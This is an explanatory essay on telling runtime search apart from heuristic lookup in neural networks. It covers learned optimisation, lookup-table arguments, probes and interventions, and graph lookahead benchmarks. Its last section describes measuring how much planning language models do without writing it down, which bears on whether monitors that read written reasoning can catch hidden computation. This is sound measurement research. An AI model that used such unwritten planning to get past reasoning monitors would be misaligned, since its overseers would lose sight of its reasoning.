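# How to tell whether a neural network searches at run time or answers from learned heuristics

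## What runtime search and heuristic lookup are

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets by trial and correction. Such networks play chess, find routes through mazes and write text. When a network gives a good answer, it may have compared possible futures while answering, which is runtime search, or it may have applied rules and stored answers acquired during training, which is heuristic lookup. The two can look the same from outside. The difference matters because a network that searches can work out an effective action in a situation unlike any in its training, while one that relies on learned rules does well only as far as those rules carry over.

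### One maze, three ways

In this maze S marks the start, G the goal and # a wall.

```
#######
#.....#
#.###.#
#S..#G#
#.###.#
#.###.#
#.....#
#######
```

Three corridors leave the start. The one to the right ends after two squares. The upper one reaches the goal in eight steps and the lower one in ten, so the correct first step is up.

A network that was trained on this exact maze may have stored the answer "go up" for it. A store of input and answer pairs is a lookup table, the extreme case of answering without search. If someone blocks the upper corridor, the stored answer is wrong.

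A network may instead apply a heuristic, a learned rule that maps features of the present input to an answer without working out consequences. "Move toward the goal" is a heuristic, and here it leads into the dead end. Another heuristic, "Go up or down, toward whichever edge of the maze is nearer", happens to give the right answer. If it did so in every maze in a test set, it would be a shortcut, a regularity in a set of problems that gives the right answer without the computation the test is meant to require.

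The third way is to follow all three corridors on the map, find a dead end, a route of eight steps and a route of ten, and pick the eight-step route. This is runtime search. The network generates several candidate courses of action, predicts their consequences, evaluates those consequences and chooses one course. To make the predictions, it needs a world model, which is an internal representation of the environment's state and how it changes.

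Lookahead is a weaker notion than search. It means computing the consequences of future steps, possibly along only one line. A network that traces the upper corridor, finds that it reaches the goal and takes it has looked eight steps ahead without comparing routes. It gets this maze right, but it would also choose the upper corridor if the lower one were shorter. The required lookahead of a problem is the number of steps ahead a solver must consider to tell the correct first step from the wrong ones. Here it is eight, because the upper route reaches the goal on the eighth step and the lower one has not reached it by then.

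Older work on planning uses the word "heuristic" in another sense, for an estimate of the distance from a state to the goal. A search program uses this estimate to decide which states to examine first (*LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, 2026). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits this approach with the chess program Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov. A network can also use such an estimate instead of searching, by stepping to the neighbouring square with the lowest estimate, which is what "move toward the goal" means.

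### Optimisers, controllers and amortisation

Much of the present interest in the question goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. The definition depends on the system's internal algorithm, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because the search for a good design was done by the person who designed it. A model that learns the output for each input separately isn't an optimiser either, however well it scores.

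This definition only partly overlaps with runtime search. It covers searches through any space, even one that contains nothing like an action with consequences. It also requires an explicit objective, but a network might compare routes well using an evaluation spread across many components.

Hubinger and colleagues also offer a toy model of when training would produce a network that searches. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a budget P of optimisation, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still in play. Equipping the network to do x bits of search at run time uses up f(x) of the budget, and the remainder goes into tuning rules, spread evenly over the N situations. Each situation then receives

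(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. It follows that one more bit of runtime search is worth having as long as it costs training fewer than N bits. The more varied the situations, the better search pays. Tic-tac-toe sits at the other end, since a few simple rules play it perfectly. The model leaves out the time a network has to answer, and Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on time to push the other way, toward rules worked out in advance.

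Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected that this definition covers only one of two things that people call optimisation. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) describes selection as a process that can try any option, gets feedback on each and is judged only by its final output. A control process follows a single path through the world and cannot undo a step. Thermostats and heat-seeking missiles are controllers. A missile may contain a simple model of the target's position and steer by a formula without comparing alternatives, so finding a world model in a network does not show that the network searches. A chess program fits both categories, because it selects each move from many options but every move it plays counts in the game. Demski presents selection and control as loose clusters and offers no formal test to distinguish them.

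Tasks differ in how much selection helps. *Searching for Search (old)*, a working draft from the AI company Conjecture, compares a maze with a hill that has a single peak. On the hill, a climber who always steps upward reaches the top without comparing routes. In a maze, the first squares of a corridor rarely show where it ends. This is one reason mazes and similar path-finding problems are convenient for testing.

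In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge (2022), then also at Conjecture, distinguished two kinds of optimisation by when the computation happens. In direct optimisation, the system takes the current situation s and looks for the action a that maximises some score U(s, a), starting afresh each time. Amortised optimisation does the heavy computation during training, which starts with a collection of situations and good answers to them and adjusts the weights w of a function f until f(s, w) comes close to those answers across the collection. The system then answers by evaluating f once, which takes little computation.

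Even with unlimited computation, the amortised optimiser reaches only the best guess that its training examples support, while the direct optimiser finds the best action. Millidge infers that in new situations an amortised system will stay close to its past behaviour, whereas a direct one can depart from it arbitrarily far. However, how well a particular network's learned mapping generalises has to be measured, and hybrids are common. The Go program AlphaGo searches through possible moves but uses a trained network to suggest promising ones and to judge positions.

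### Search made of heuristics

These definitions suit programs that people write, but it is less clear whether they suit what training produces. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) notes that familiar search algorithms generate candidates, evaluate them and use the results to narrow the field. People often look for constraints first, which lets them discard most possibilities without listing them. Someone planning a trip overseas, for example, can start by assuming that the route probably includes an airport. A network that searched this way would not contain anything recognisable as a complete route.

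*Searching for Searching for Search* (Hudson, 2024), a reply to that line of research, argues that the contrast between search and heuristics is a matter of degree. A network has a limited number of steps to answer, so it has to approximate any open-ended search with heuristics. Hudson lists ten operations that a search may use, including generating, eliminating, comparing, merging and splitting options. Binary search and gradient descent, for example, use different ones. Hudson concludes that a definition broad enough to cover all such algorithms is useless for finding search in a network. It may be more practical to look for the operations one at a time.

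The argument is weaker than it might seem, because a chess program also comes down to simple instructions and still searches. Together, its instructions make up a search because some produce options, others score them, and the scores determine the move. But Hudson is right that a yes-or-no answer may not exist. A network could compare routes for three steps and use a heuristic for the rest, or compare routes in some mazes and head straight for the goal in others.

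*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a mixture. Ye and colleagues trained small networks on graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) with links between some of them. The task was to decide for every pair of nodes whether a path joins them. Networks with two layers got almost every new random graph of 20 nodes entirely right, but almost none that consisted of two separate chains of ten. For a simplified design, Ye and colleagues proved that, assuming certain symmetries, the learned weights split into two parts. One part follows links outward from a node, while the other ignores paths and predicts a connection wherever both nodes have many links. Training on graphs with paths too long for the network to follow strengthened the second part. The first part is an algorithm but not a search, because deciding whether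 a path exists involves no choice between routes. A network that contains both parts can't be classified as just an algorithm or just a heuristic.

### Layers, activations and attention

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes its input in pieces called tokens, typically words or parts of words, and holds a list of numbers for each token's position. These numbers and all the others the network computes on a given input are its activations. A forward pass is one run from input to output through a fixed number of layers.

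Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, describe the layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer adds to what is already there:

new activations = old activations + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes a query, scores how well the other positions match it, and adds in a mixture of their contents in proportion to the scores. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the contents of each position separately. Because the contributions of the heads and the MLP are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one and see what changes. A circuit is a set of these components and the connections between them that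 together produce some behaviour.

### Where search can take place

Search inside one forward pass has to fit into the network's layers. It can examine many candidates in parallel, but steps that depend on each other need successive layers, and NicholasKees and janus point out that an ordinary transformer must learn a routine again in every layer where it needs it. But Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 32 layers are enough to decide connectivity in graphs of up to 128 nodes, and that 80 layers are enough for about two billion nodes. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The networks of Ye and colleagues failed on chains short enough for two layers of the simplified design to handle.

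A recurrent network runs the same layers repeatedly and carries activations from one step to the next, so it can reuse a routine and keep improving a plan. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist with some signs of this: the plan improves from step to step, the network drops a route that turns out to be blocked, and it extends several partial plans at once.

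Language models can also search in the text they write, because each token becomes input to the next forward pass. A model can write down a route, reject it and try another. A search trace is a written record of the steps of a search. It can be training text or text the model writes before its answer.

Finally, an outside program can run the search and use the network only for suggestions or scores. *Transformers in the Dark* starts with this setup and examines whether the transformer could do the search itself. Strong play by the combined system is not evidence that the network searches on its own, so a claim about search has to specify where the search happens.

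### What each hypothesis predicts

In a behavioural test, a researcher changes the problem and observes the system's answers. The researcher can require more lookahead, move a wall, or retarget the system, which means giving it a new objective and checking whether the same computation works for that objective.

Tests of internals begin with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a chosen property out of a network's activations, such as the square the network will occupy three moves later. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the network planned. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, though the task takes no planning. Failure is also hard to interpret, since the network may hold its candidates in a form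 the probe cannot detect.

Interventions therefore change the activations and measure the effect. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another input. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. Steering adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the activations to push the network toward a particular plan or answer.

The table shows what to expect under each of four hypotheses in its pure form. No single row is enough to tell which hypothesis is true, partly because a large enough lookup table could reproduce any finite set of answers.

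| Test | Stored answers | General heuristics | Lookahead along one line | Search over several lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater required lookahead | Accuracy depends on whether training included the problem, whatever its depth | Accuracy drops once surface features point to the wrong first step | Accuracy holds up to some depth if the first line tried is a good one | Accuracy holds until depth or number of candidates exceeds the available computation |
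| Changed structure, such as a moved wall | The network repeats the old answer or fails | The answer is right only where the rule still fits | The network detects a block on its line but misses a better route elsewhere | The network switches to the new best route |
| New goal | The old answer persists | The answer adapts only if the rule takes the goal as an input | The network can tell whether its line reaches the new goal, but has no alternatives to compare | The same computation finds a route to the new goal, provided the goal is an input to the evaluation |
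| Probes | Probes find the answer, and future states only by correlation | Probes find features of the present state, and future states only by correlation | Probes find future states along the chosen line | Probes also find states on rejected lines, and perhaps their scores |
| Interventions | Changing an apparent future state leaves the answer as it was | Changing a present feature alters the answer; changing an apparent future state does not | Changing a state on the line alters the first step | Lowering the score of the best candidate makes the network choose the runner-up |

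## Why passing finite tests cannot prove search

A perfect score on a finite test does not prove that a network searched, because a program can get the same score by looking up stored answers. If the test has a thousand mazes, the program needs a list of those mazes and their solutions. A longer test can be passed the same way with a longer list.

It may seem that the trouble is too little testing, and that the network's answers to every possible input would settle the matter. They wouldn't. A language model reads at most some number L of tokens, and each token comes from a fixed vocabulary of V items. The number of possible inputs is therefore

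V + V² + … + V^L

which is enormous but finite. A function on a finite set of inputs can always be written out as a list of inputs and outputs. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the list can hold probabilities instead of single answers. Someone who knew the model's complete behaviour would still face two possibilities, a system that searches and a table with the same entries.

This is a point about proof. It leaves open how plausible the table is, and most of the dispute has been about that.

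### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block developed the best-known version of the argument. He argued against a view based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to this view, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever the judge types.

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines the finite set of conversations that people could type in an hour. Programmers pick out the ones in which one party always responds sensibly and record them on tape for a machine to use. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on. Block calls this a string-searching machine, but it searches only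 for a matching record. It doesn't predict the consequences of its replies or compare them, so it performs no runtime search.

Block's machine can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He also extends the argument beyond conversation. An intelligent creature could have eyes that deliver pictures made of a limited number of black and white dots. It could receive only finitely many sequences of these pictures in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each.

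Block concludes only that one kind of processing is not intelligent, and he leaves open what intelligence requires. Martians with a very different psychology from ours could still be intelligent. Similarly, the table shows that whether a network searches depends on its internals, but a network could search differently from a chess program.

Block also describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, and they do all the searching behind Jones's moves. A tester who gives a language model access to other software likewise has to rule out that the software is doing the search.

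### The reply from size

One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block estimates that there are around 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. This reply is much less helpful to someone who suspects that an actual network is a table. The network fits in a computer, so the table would have to fit there too.

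The computer scientist Hector Levesque illustrates this with a simpler task in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He imagines a person in a room who cannot add but has to give the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers. One book in the room lists the answer for every possible set of numbers. It would need 10^200 entries, while Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. A partial book with 10^20 entries, roughly the most Levesque thought anyone could store, would have a 1 in 10^180 chance of covering a randomly chosen problem.

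Another book, no thicker than a pamphlet, gives all the answers using a table of sums for pairs of single digits and a procedure for adding each column and carrying. Levesque argues that a person who memorises it has learned to add. He also considers a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. Someone who uses it repeatedly to add up a list is still adding, but with very large "digits". So a procedure can use lookup without being only lookup. Likewise, a network that retrieves a stored score for each candidate route could still be searching.

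Levesque concedes that small tasks are different. A person can add just two ten-digit numbers by consulting the device once, and doing only that does not amount to knowing how to add.

Stuart Shieber, also a computer scientist, connects size to testing. A test covers only a sample of the possible inputs, and a table could contain just the sample. But the machine doesn't know the sample in advance. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, supposes that a machine responds sensibly to at most half of all possible sequences of messages. If the tester draws k sequences at random, the probability that the machine succeeds on more than three quarters of them is below

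e^(−k/16)

For k = 1,000 that is about 1 in 10^27. Success on a random sample is therefore strong evidence of success on a large fraction of the whole space, and a table that covers that much has to be huge.

The size of the store depends on the length of the conversation. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates the longest test that a memorising machine could pass. If speech carries about 17 bits of information per second, each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A machine with a store the size of the universe, holding one bit per Planck volume (the smallest physically meaningful volume), could pass a test of about 37 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the store reduces this to about 27 seconds. With a store one mile in radius, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit would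 be less than six seconds.

Shieber grants that Block is right in principle. His own argument accepts a tiny probability of error in place of logical proof, and it needs an assumption about how much the machine can store. Block had anticipated this kind of argument. He replies that defining intelligence as sensible behaviour produced without an explosion in the resources used adds a condition on internal processing, which is what he was arguing for. This matters less to a tester than to a philosopher because a network's size is usually easy to find out, but a verdict that relies on that size is not based on behaviour alone.

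In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues that the resources a computation requires are more than a practical matter, even once we know that it can be done. He applies this to several philosophical problems, including the Turing test, where he discusses a "lookup table argument". One can accept that such a table is logically possible and still dispute how much follows from that, given the resources it would require.

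### Search that happened earlier

Drew McDermott, who worked on AI at Yale, accepts that the table would be impossibly large but questions whether it would be as stupid as Block thinks. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he estimates that even a judge restricted mostly to common words could type about 10^367 different messages at each turn. A table covering fifty exchanges would then need more than 10^17,500 entries.

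McDermott asks where the entries could come from. Suppose a program held conversations by modelling a person's mind. An automatic procedure could replace the step that reads the judge's message with a separate branch for each possible message. Inside a branch the message is fixed, so the procedure can work out the reply in advance and store it. Repeating this for every later turn until the hour runs out leaves only a table of messages and replies, and the program's behaviour never changes. McDermott sees no point at which the program would lose its mental states, if it had any, and concludes that its final form as a table doesn't show that it lacks them. He concedes that the argument won't persuade someone who denies that a computational model of a mind is possible.

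Whether or not this argument works for intelligence, it doesn't carry over to runtime search. The same procedure could turn a chess program into a table of its moves. The program compared continuations while the procedure was building the table, but looking up a move involves no such comparison. The table is an extreme case of amortisation, because all the search happened earlier. Good answers may show that something searched at some point, but not that the network searches when it answers.

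A program could also be only partly converted, so that it looks up its replies to familiar positions and searches in the rest. A tester who tried only familiar positions would find no sign of the search, however many they tried.

### Counting a path problem

The argument from size is easy to apply to the kind of problem researchers give to networks. For example, a star-shaped graph might have a start node at the centre and five branches, each a chain of five nodes. Each of the 26 nodes gets a different name from a list of fifty. The goal is the node at the end of one branch, and the solver has to name the first node on the way there.

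There are 50 × 49 × … × 25 ways to name the nodes, or about 4.9 × 10^40. Swapping two whole branches leaves the graph unchanged, so this counts every graph 5! = 120 times. Each graph has five possible goals. The number of different problems is therefore

(50! / 24!) × 5 / 120 ≈ 2 × 10^39

There are 2 × 10^27 problems for every parameter in a model with a trillion parameters, or adjustable weights. At 16 bits per parameter, the whole model holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Recording which of five branches is correct takes at least 2.3 bits, so the model has room for about 7 × 10^12 answers, even if it stores nothing else and needs no space to record which problem each answer belongs to. That is about one answer for every 3 × 10^26 problems. A model that only looked up stored answers would have to guess on practically every new problem and would get about 20% right.

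The number of possible problems falls quickly as the problems get smaller. With two branches of two nodes each and ten possible names, there are only 30,240 problems, and a modest network could memorise them all.

Now suppose, setting storage aside, that a table does cover 90% of the problems and fails on the others. Its chance of passing 100 fresh problems drawn at random is

0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003

or about 0.003%. If it guesses among the five branches when it has no entry, its accuracy rises to 92% and its chance of a perfect score to about 0.02%. A table that covers 99% is much harder to catch, since it passes more than a third of the time. In the star problem this hardly matters, because covering even half of the problems would take about 10^39 entries.

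How much a passed test shows depends on how the tester chooses the problems. If they come from a published collection that was in the training data, the network could pass by recalling the answers, however few other problems it can solve. Random drawing can miss failures that occur only on rare structures. For example, a test on a hundred random graphs would probably have missed the failure of Ye and colleagues' networks on separate chains.

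### What counting leaves open

These calculations rule out a literal lookup table, which hardly anyone believes networks use. The serious alternative to search is a compact set of rules that generalises to new problems, and counting the problems cannot rule it out.

McDermott gives an example of how fast a table can shrink. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. An exhaustive table needs separate entries for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A program that can store the name in a slot and retrieve it needs only one rule. Block had suggested that tricks might make his machine small enough to build, though he thought they would only postpone the explosion in its size. McDermott objects that a program with enough tricks to pass would no longer be the table Block described.

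The star problem shrinks even more. The particular names don't affect the solution, so if a solver treats them as variables, the 2 × 10^39 problems become one. A short rule solves it by beginning at the goal and following the links back until the next node is the start. Nothing branches on the way back, so the solver never has to compare routes. The rule works for every problem, including those with names the solver hasn't seen before, so a solver can get a perfect score on star graphs without searching.

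In other cases even tracing a line is unnecessary. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing objects from heaps. Each turn a player takes any number from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. With ten heaps of up to a thousand objects there are about 10^30 positions. Yet a player can win from every winnable position by writing the heap sizes in binary and always leaving an even number of 1s in each column. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5, for instance, the rule is to take two from the first, leaving

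```
1 = 001
4 = 100
5 = 101
```

The player doesn't have to consider any of the opponent's replies. A program that searched every continuation to the end of the game could make the same moves, so neither a complete record of play nor a limit on memory would distinguish the two.

Levesque's argument cannot show that a network searches. He says that once lookup is impossible, any procedure that takes the numbers apart and produces correct sums deserves the name "addition". That works because "addition" names a result, whereas runtime search is one particular way of reaching a result, and there are often others. Learned rules also needn't be as elegant as the one for Nim. A network may have thousands of rough rules that each cover a few situations, as researchers have reported for models trained on the board game Othello.

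### Resource limits, fresh problems and known comparisons

A behavioural test can still provide evidence of search if the tester states which alternatives it is meant to exclude. To exclude lookup tables, the tester must state a resource limit. For the Turing test, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) suggests limiting a machine's memory to within an order of magnitude of a human's, noting that a machine that stored the best move for each of some 10^40 chess positions would not be thinking about chess. For a neural network, the tester should compare the number of parameters and the precision of each with the number of distinct problems, ignoring differences that don't affect the answer, such as the names in the star graph. The tester should also state the number of layers and the amount of text the network may write before answering, since these limit how much searching it could do.

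The test problems should be new to the network, which is easiest to ensure by generating them after training ends. Some should be random, to estimate overall accuracy. Others should have structures that are rare in a random sample and on which a plausible rule would fail.

Rules are harder to exclude than tables because there is no general way to count them. The practical remedy is to give the same test to systems whose workings are known. For a maze test, these might include a program that compares routes up to a fixed depth, one that always steps toward the goal, one that traces a single path back from the goal, and one that copies the answer to the most similar training maze. If the program that always steps toward the goal scores 90%, the same score from a network is no evidence of search. Nor does a network's failure on the largest mazes count against search if the program that compares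 routes fails there too.

Such comparisons also show how strongly a pass supports search. Suppose a known searcher passes a test 95% of the time. If a rule-based program passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the odds that a network is searching rather than following that rule by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the rule-based program passes only 1% of the time, the factor is 95.

Tests of internals also need to be checked on networks whose method is known. A tester can train a second network of the same design on a task that a simple rule solves. If a probe finds "future moves" just as easily in that network, it has not detected planning. The tester can also set a network's weights by hand so that it carries out a known search. If the probe finds nothing there, it is too weak for its failure on other networks to mean much.

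A test can rule out only the heuristics that somebody thought to compare the network against, and the network may have learned a different one. Passing a test that defeats every known heuristic makes it more likely that the network searches, but how much more depends on how hard people have tried to solve the test without searching.

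## Measuring accuracy against the number of steps of lookahead

A tester can increase the number of steps of lookahead a problem requires and record how accuracy changes. The accuracy curve depends on the network's method, but also on how the tester built the problems, how often a guess is right and what the network saw in training.

### Counting the steps

Graphs suit this test because the tester can count the steps exactly. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used graphs whose links run in one direction and never lead back to an earlier node. The network reads a list of links, a start and a goal, and has to name the next node on a path to the goal. They define the lookahead of a problem as

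L = min(|P|, max |S_i|)

where P is the path from start to goal and |P| is its number of links. The S_i are the other paths that leave the start and share no later node with P.

For example, let the start be A and the goal G:

```
A → B → C → D → G
A → E → F
A → H
```

The path to the goal has four links and the longest other path has two, so L = min(4, 2) = 2. A solver that follows all three branches at the same time finds a dead end at H after one step and another at F after two. Only B is left, so the solver can answer before reaching the goal.

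If the second branch is longer, say A → E → F → I → J → K, then L = min(4, 5) = 4, because the solver reaches the goal on the fourth step, before the wrong branch ends. Distance to the goal is a poor measure on its own, because a goal twenty steps away needs a lookahead of only one if every other branch stops after a single step.

The formula assumes a solver that works forward from the start. A solver that follows the links backwards from G passes D and C and reaches B, which is next to A, after three links in both versions of the graph. A solver that works from both ends at once needs even fewer sequential steps. The number of sequential steps a network needs therefore depends on its method as well as on L, which is a property of the problem.

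### Removing the shortcuts

Generating test graphs at random produces very few deep problems. In what Saparov and colleagues call the naive set, each node gets between one and four incoming links from randomly chosen earlier nodes, and the start and goal are random too. Most of these graphs have a lookahead of one or two, and with 41 nodes, a lookahead above six almost never occurs. A network that looks two steps ahead and guesses on deeper problems would therefore get a high average score.

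Star graphs let the tester set the depth directly. But they are very regular. If the links point outward, the start is the only node without an incoming link, and every other node has exactly one. To stop networks from exploiting such patterns, Saparov and colleagues built a balanced set as follows:

1. Lay out a chain of L links from the start to the goal.
2. Attach one or more other chains of L or L + 1 links to the start, so that no wrong branch ends early.
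3. Add a chain of random length that leads into the start.
4. Add more nodes with up to three links in each direction, mostly to nodes that already have many, so that the number of links doesn't give away a node's role.
5. Shuffle the names of the nodes.

The researchers uniformly sampled L, the number of steps of lookahead a problem requires, so deep problems were as common as shallow ones. Chess researchers can't set the required lookahead this precisely, so they have instead discarded puzzles that a weaker network solves.

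Scoring that accepts any valid solution can also let a shortcut pass. In Blocksworld, a planning problem, the solver moves blocks one at a time to turn one set of towers into another. Putting every block on the table and then building the new towers from the bottom up works for towers of any height. This strategy needs no lookahead, but it takes more moves than necessary. Mozer, Swersky and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, examined whether language models reason optimally on this problem or use simple and possibly inefficient strategies. They separately varied the height of the towers, the number of towers and the number of goal blocks. They also posed the same problem as a graph to remove any help from the familiar setting.

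The chance of a lucky guess has to be taken into account too. Suppose every test graph is a star with 41 nodes. There is room for ten branches of four nodes or two branches of twenty. A network that picks a branch at random is right 10% of the time at depth 4 and 50% at depth 20, so its accuracy rises as the problems get deeper. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, correct for this with a score they call skill. For k branches,

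skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Guessing gives a skill of 0 and a perfect record gives 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches but 0.67 with ten. Skill can also be negative, for instance when a network names nodes that aren't next to the start.

### The curves to expect

Suppose a network answers a share c of the test problems from a lookup table and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is c + (1 − c)/k, which the formula converts to a skill of c. On new problems, its skill is zero at every depth because the table holds none of them.

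If some test problems also appeared in training, a lookup table can produce accuracy that falls as the required lookahead increases, because there are usually more deep problems than shallow ones and the table holds a smaller share of them. For star graphs with two branches and ten possible node names, a table just large enough to hold every problem with two-node branches could hold only 5% of those with three-node branches and 0.8% of those with four-node branches.

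A network that follows one link per layer should do well until the number of steps exceeds its number of layers, and then do no better than guessing. If it gets each step right with probability p, its skill declines gradually, to about p^L at L steps. A network can also double its reach with each layer. If one layer has computed that B is two steps from A and that D is two steps from B, the next can combine these results to place D four steps from A. Six such layers reach up to 2^6 = 64 steps.

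The table gives the skill that each method would produce, assuming that the network guesses among the branches whenever its method fails.

| Method | L = 3 | L = 6 | L = 12 | L = 24 | L = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers, tested on new problems | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A surface clue that works in 60% of problems at any depth | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One step per layer, six layers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
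| Reach doubles with each layer, six layers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each step right 95% of the time, enough layers | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The number of layers helps distinguish two of these methods. A seventh layer would move the drop in accuracy from six steps to seven in a network that takes one step per layer, and from 64 to 128 in one that doubles its reach with each layer. The number of available steps is less obvious for a large language model. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much a model can compute in sequence without writing any of it down. This measure can give a tester a rough idea of where to expect a drop, though trained networks often look ahead far fewer steps than their layers allow.

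### The same network with different training sets

Saparov and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers of the same design on each of their three sets. Each network trained on 883 million examples of graphs with up to 41 nodes. With 41 nodes, the largest possible lookahead is 20, because the path to the goal and one wrong branch of the same length use up all the nodes.

The network trained on the naive set had low accuracy at larger lookaheads, including five, which was rare in its training data. The network trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs and less well on naive ones. The network trained on the balanced set was close to perfect on all three kinds of graph. Someone who tested only the first network might have mistaken the effect of its training data for an inability of transformers of this size to look five steps ahead.

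Saparov and colleagues also trained a network on balanced graphs with lookaheads of up to 12 steps. It generalised to 13 and 14 but no further. When they examined the networks' internals, they found a general method in which each layer extends the set of nodes known to be reachable from each node. The accuracy results alone would suggest a rule that fits only the range seen in training. Saparov and colleagues attribute the limit to the layers not always combining the largest sets available. Training never required this, since six layers were more than enough for 12 steps.

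When eight-layer networks were trained from 14 random initializations for each graph size, the share that learned the task fell to almost zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks did not learn more reliably on graphs of up to 31 nodes. A network may therefore fail at some lookahead depth because training never found a method that its layers could have carried out.

### The star-graph failure

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan had already reported a failure of this kind in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). They trained transformers to write the whole path through a star graph, from the centre to the goal at the end of one branch.

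In standard training, a network predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. During training, once it has been given the first node of the path, it can get the rest right by following the branch one link at a time. Only the first node requires lookahead, and the network doesn't learn to find it. When it has to write a path by itself, it picks a branch at random and follows it to the end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut it learns in training the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its questioner.

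Transformers solved the same graphs perfectly when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained them to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre. In that direction, every step, including the first, requires following only a single link. Xu and colleagues add that the original experiments did not cover shallow graphs, where a network might have succeeded even in the forward direction.

### The Depth Ceiling

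Xu and colleagues wanted to know how much planning a language model can do without writing it down, because some safety methods rely on reading a model's written reasoning. They kept the star graph but asked only for the first node, which removes the part of the path that a network can copy. They also shuffled the node names and the order of the links, and kept the test graphs out of the training data.

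Each training run used a single depth m and a single number of branches k, which was 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10. Because the depth was fixed, the network could not learn shallow problems first and extend its method to deeper ones, as a network trained by Saparov and colleagues could. It had to learn the whole method at once, from only the final answer. Testing began at m = 3, because at m = 2 the answer is just the node linked to the goal.

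A model counts as having latent planning capacity at depth m if, for at least one value of k, it reaches a score that a guesser would reach with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. On 100 problems with ten branches, a guesser gets about ten right, and a model needs only 26 to meet this threshold. With two branches, it needs 72. The reported ceilings are therefore the greatest depths at which a model does detectably better than guessing, and it may still be wrong most of the time at those depths.

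| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best fine-tuned models | Fine-tuned at depth 5, tested on deeper graphs | 8 |

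The small transformer was perfect at depth 3 with up to five branches and no better than guessing at depth 4. Increasing its layers from eight to 16 or 32 made no difference. During training it first learned to name any node next to the start, which amounts to guessing. Then either its accuracy rose quite suddenly to near-perfect, or it began to memorise the training graphs, which did not improve its accuracy on new ones. The fine-tuned language models went through the same two stages.

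A larger model helped more with branches than with depth. Qwen2.5-7B solved graphs with ten branches at depth 3, where the small transformer failed, but it also failed at depth 4. Graph size doesn't explain the depth limit, because GPT-4o solved 31-node graphs with ten branches of three nodes but failed on 13-node graphs with two branches of six.

The results at depth 5 are inconsistent. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect with four or five branches but no better than guessing with two, three or ten. GPT-4o failed only with four. Both models solved larger graphs while failing on smaller ones of the same depth, which would not happen if they were unable to compute five steps. It seems more likely that the models learned the method in some training runs but not in others.

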